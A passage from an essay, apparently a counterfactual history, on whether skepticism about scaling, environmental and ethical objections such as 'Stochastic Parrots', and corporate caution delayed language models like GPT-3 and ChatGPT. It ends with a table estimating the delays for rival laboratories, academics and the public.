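Even a prominent skeptic inside a company could not necessarily prevent it from building large models. Meta trained OPT-175B while Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

### Objections about energy, cost and harm

Some critics opposed scaling for reasons that did not depend on whether it worked. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the carbon emissions from training language systems. They found that a single training run of BERT emitted roughly as much as one passenger's flight across the United States. Their most quoted estimate was that an automated search for a better Transformer design had emitted as much as five cars do over their lifetimes, including fuel.

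The figure for the search was much too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, calculated that the actual emissions were about 88 times lower, partly because the search had used a much smaller model than Strubell's group assumed. They also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as ten cars by Strubell's measure. Although that is a lot for one experiment, it is little for a large company, so emissions alone were unlikely to stop anyone.

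Strubell and her coauthors were also concerned about who could afford to do research. They asked researchers to report how much computation their models needed, and recommended shared computing for universities. Roy Schwartz and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI made a related proposal the same year in "Green AI". They described the cost of a result R as:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of experiments needed to find good settings. Most papers reported accuracy but left out part of the total computation, so Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to judge work by its efficiency as well. They considered expensive research valuable and did not want to end it.

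Gwern ridiculed such proposals, suggesting that "green AI" was green with envy. He argued more seriously that it is easier to make something efficient after it exists. The falling cost of GPT-3-like models supports this argument, although the environmental critics could answer that total energy use rises if cheaper training leads companies to train more models. By 2022 the ACL's reviewing system asked authors to report their models' size and computing budget, but did not limit either.

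The best-known objections came from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published in March 2021. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell, had asked Bender on Twitter whether she knew of any papers on the possible downsides of ever larger language models. Besides repeating that a model trained on form does not learn meaning, the paper raised several practical concerns:

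- The environmental costs fall on people who are unlikely to benefit from the models, such as speakers of languages the models handle poorly.
- Text from the web overrepresents the views of people who write a lot online, and contains abuse and stereotypes that a model can reproduce.
- Developers collect more text than they can document, so nobody knows what the models have learned from.
- Fluent output makes the models useful to people who want to deceive others.

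They recommended that developers consider these costs before building a model and spend more on selecting and documenting its training text. They argued for building models differently, and sometimes not building them, even if larger models kept improving.

Google's response shows how little power the critics had inside the company. In November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. On 2 December the company told her it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on reducing bias and energy use. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, citing violations of its code of conduct.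 It announced LaMDA, a large conversational model, in May 2021 and PaLM in 2022.

Concern about harm had more influence on what companies released. Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google had not released LaMDA, and that her managers were genuinely worried about misuse. In August 2022, Google began letting people in the United States sign up to try limited LaMDA demonstrations. In November 2022, Meta opened a demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and took it down after three days because critics showed that it produced convincing nonsense. Researchers could still download the model.

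These objections could have delayed public use by making companies more cautious about releasing models they had already trained. But the objections would probably have been less forceful without GPT-3, because it created some of the pressure that led to "Stochastic Parrots". Bender recalled that Gebru's colleagues wanted to match OpenAI's larger model.

### Earlier changes of method in NLP

In a 2023 paper, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Sireesh Gururaja, Strubell and colleagues studied how academic NLP researchers change their minds. They interviewed 26 researchers of varying seniority and analyzed publications from ACL conferences. The interviewees described a cycle. After a paper shows that a new method works well, researchers rush to apply it to every available problem. When the easy gains run out, some researchers explore alternatives.

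NLP had already adopted methods that some researchers doubted, including statistical methods in the 1990s and neural networks in the 2010s. In 1988, a group at IBM submitted a paper on statistical translation to a leading conference, and one reviewer wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference published the paper anyway, and within about fifteen years statistical methods dominated research on translation. Neural translation spread faster. Researchers published the first strong results in 2014, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

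Gururaja and colleagues also found changes without a clear precedent, including the field's growing reliance on a few shared software tools. A researcher who already uses these tools can try a new model in an afternoon, which may partly explain why adoption sped up. On this evidence, even strong hostility to scaling would probably have lasted at most a few years once larger models clearly worked better.

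The earlier methods won on tests that the field already accepted, but the best fine-tuned systems still beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE. GPT-3's main advantage was that it could attempt many tasks from a short prompt. If nobody had been able to try this, academics could have kept fine-tuning smaller models and improving their scores, with little reason to notice what they were missing. A delay of more than a few months is therefore more plausible for academics than for DeepMind.

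### ChatGPT and the arms race

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, changed academic NLP much more abruptly than GPT-3 had. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a major NLP conference a week later, people asked whether it would be the last one. Within days, Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, learned that the company had fired part of its research team and that the rest would have to build or adapt large models. Callison-Burch said that he had not predicted ChatGPT but was prepared for it because he had been through the same experience with GPT-3.

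ChatGPT was a smaller technical advance over GPT-3 than the reaction to it suggests. OpenAI had finished training its underlying model in early 2022, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. As Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* points out, the chat format made a prompt a question to answer rather than a text to continue. ChatGPT was also free and required no programming. The newsletter attributes the claim that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months to OpenAI, but analysts at the bank UBS estimated that figure from web traffic.

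GPT-3's release did not by itself bring mass adoption, which took another two and a half years, and it may not have been necessary. Former Google researchers who had worked on Meena and LaMDA opened Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in September 2022. Their work on chatbots had begun before GPT-3. But OpenAI learned a good deal from selling GPT-3, and it used its customers' prompts to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Without customers in 2020, it would have had to collect such prompts another way or start later.

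In 2020, Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organizations change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that scientists who know a problem has an answer are already about halfway to it. If Wiener was right, OpenAI's competitors should have imitated GPT-3 quickly, unless they were too skeptical to see what it had proved.

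Elsewhere in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start a race to build systems a hundred times larger that learned from text, images and video and trained on thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 he added a note answering, "Roughly, yes." His forecast had been wrong, and he had overestimated how long skepticism would restrain companies with the means to compete. The note does not establish how much of the race GPT-3 caused. A few laboratories were competing by 2021, but the race became much broader after ChatGPT, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, merged its two main AI laboratories.

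### How long the delay might have been

The ranges below are judgements, because no calculation gives a delay for all three groups. They assume that OpenAI and its rivals remained free to publish or release a large model later.

| Group | What it would have done later | Likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival laboratories | Train models comparable to GPT-3 | 3 to 12 months |
| Academic researchers | Reorganize much of their work around such models | 6 to 18 months |
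| The public | Use a general chatbot on a large scale | 6 to 24 months |

The range for laboratories is narrower than Cottier's because the scaling laws would still have been public and DeepMind had already begun to scale up its language models. OpenAI would still have been convinced that scaling worked. If it had released a large model in early 2021, that would have ended most of the delay. A delay of more than a year would have required OpenAI, DeepMind and Google all to hesitate while the cost kept falling.

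Academics had the most freedom to act on their doubts, but only in their own work. They depended on companies for access to models, so they could hardly have adopted one before a laboratory made it available. They would have delayed longer than the laboratories because their benchmarks gave them little reason to look for what GPT-3 could do.

The delay in public adoption would have depended mainly on when a company released a capable, easy-to-use chatbot. Concern about harm might have kept Google from releasing one, as it did in reality, and OpenAI would have had less experience with customers. The upper end of the range allows for both. Doubts about whether language models understand anything would have added little to the delay, since people could try a free chatbot without settling that question.
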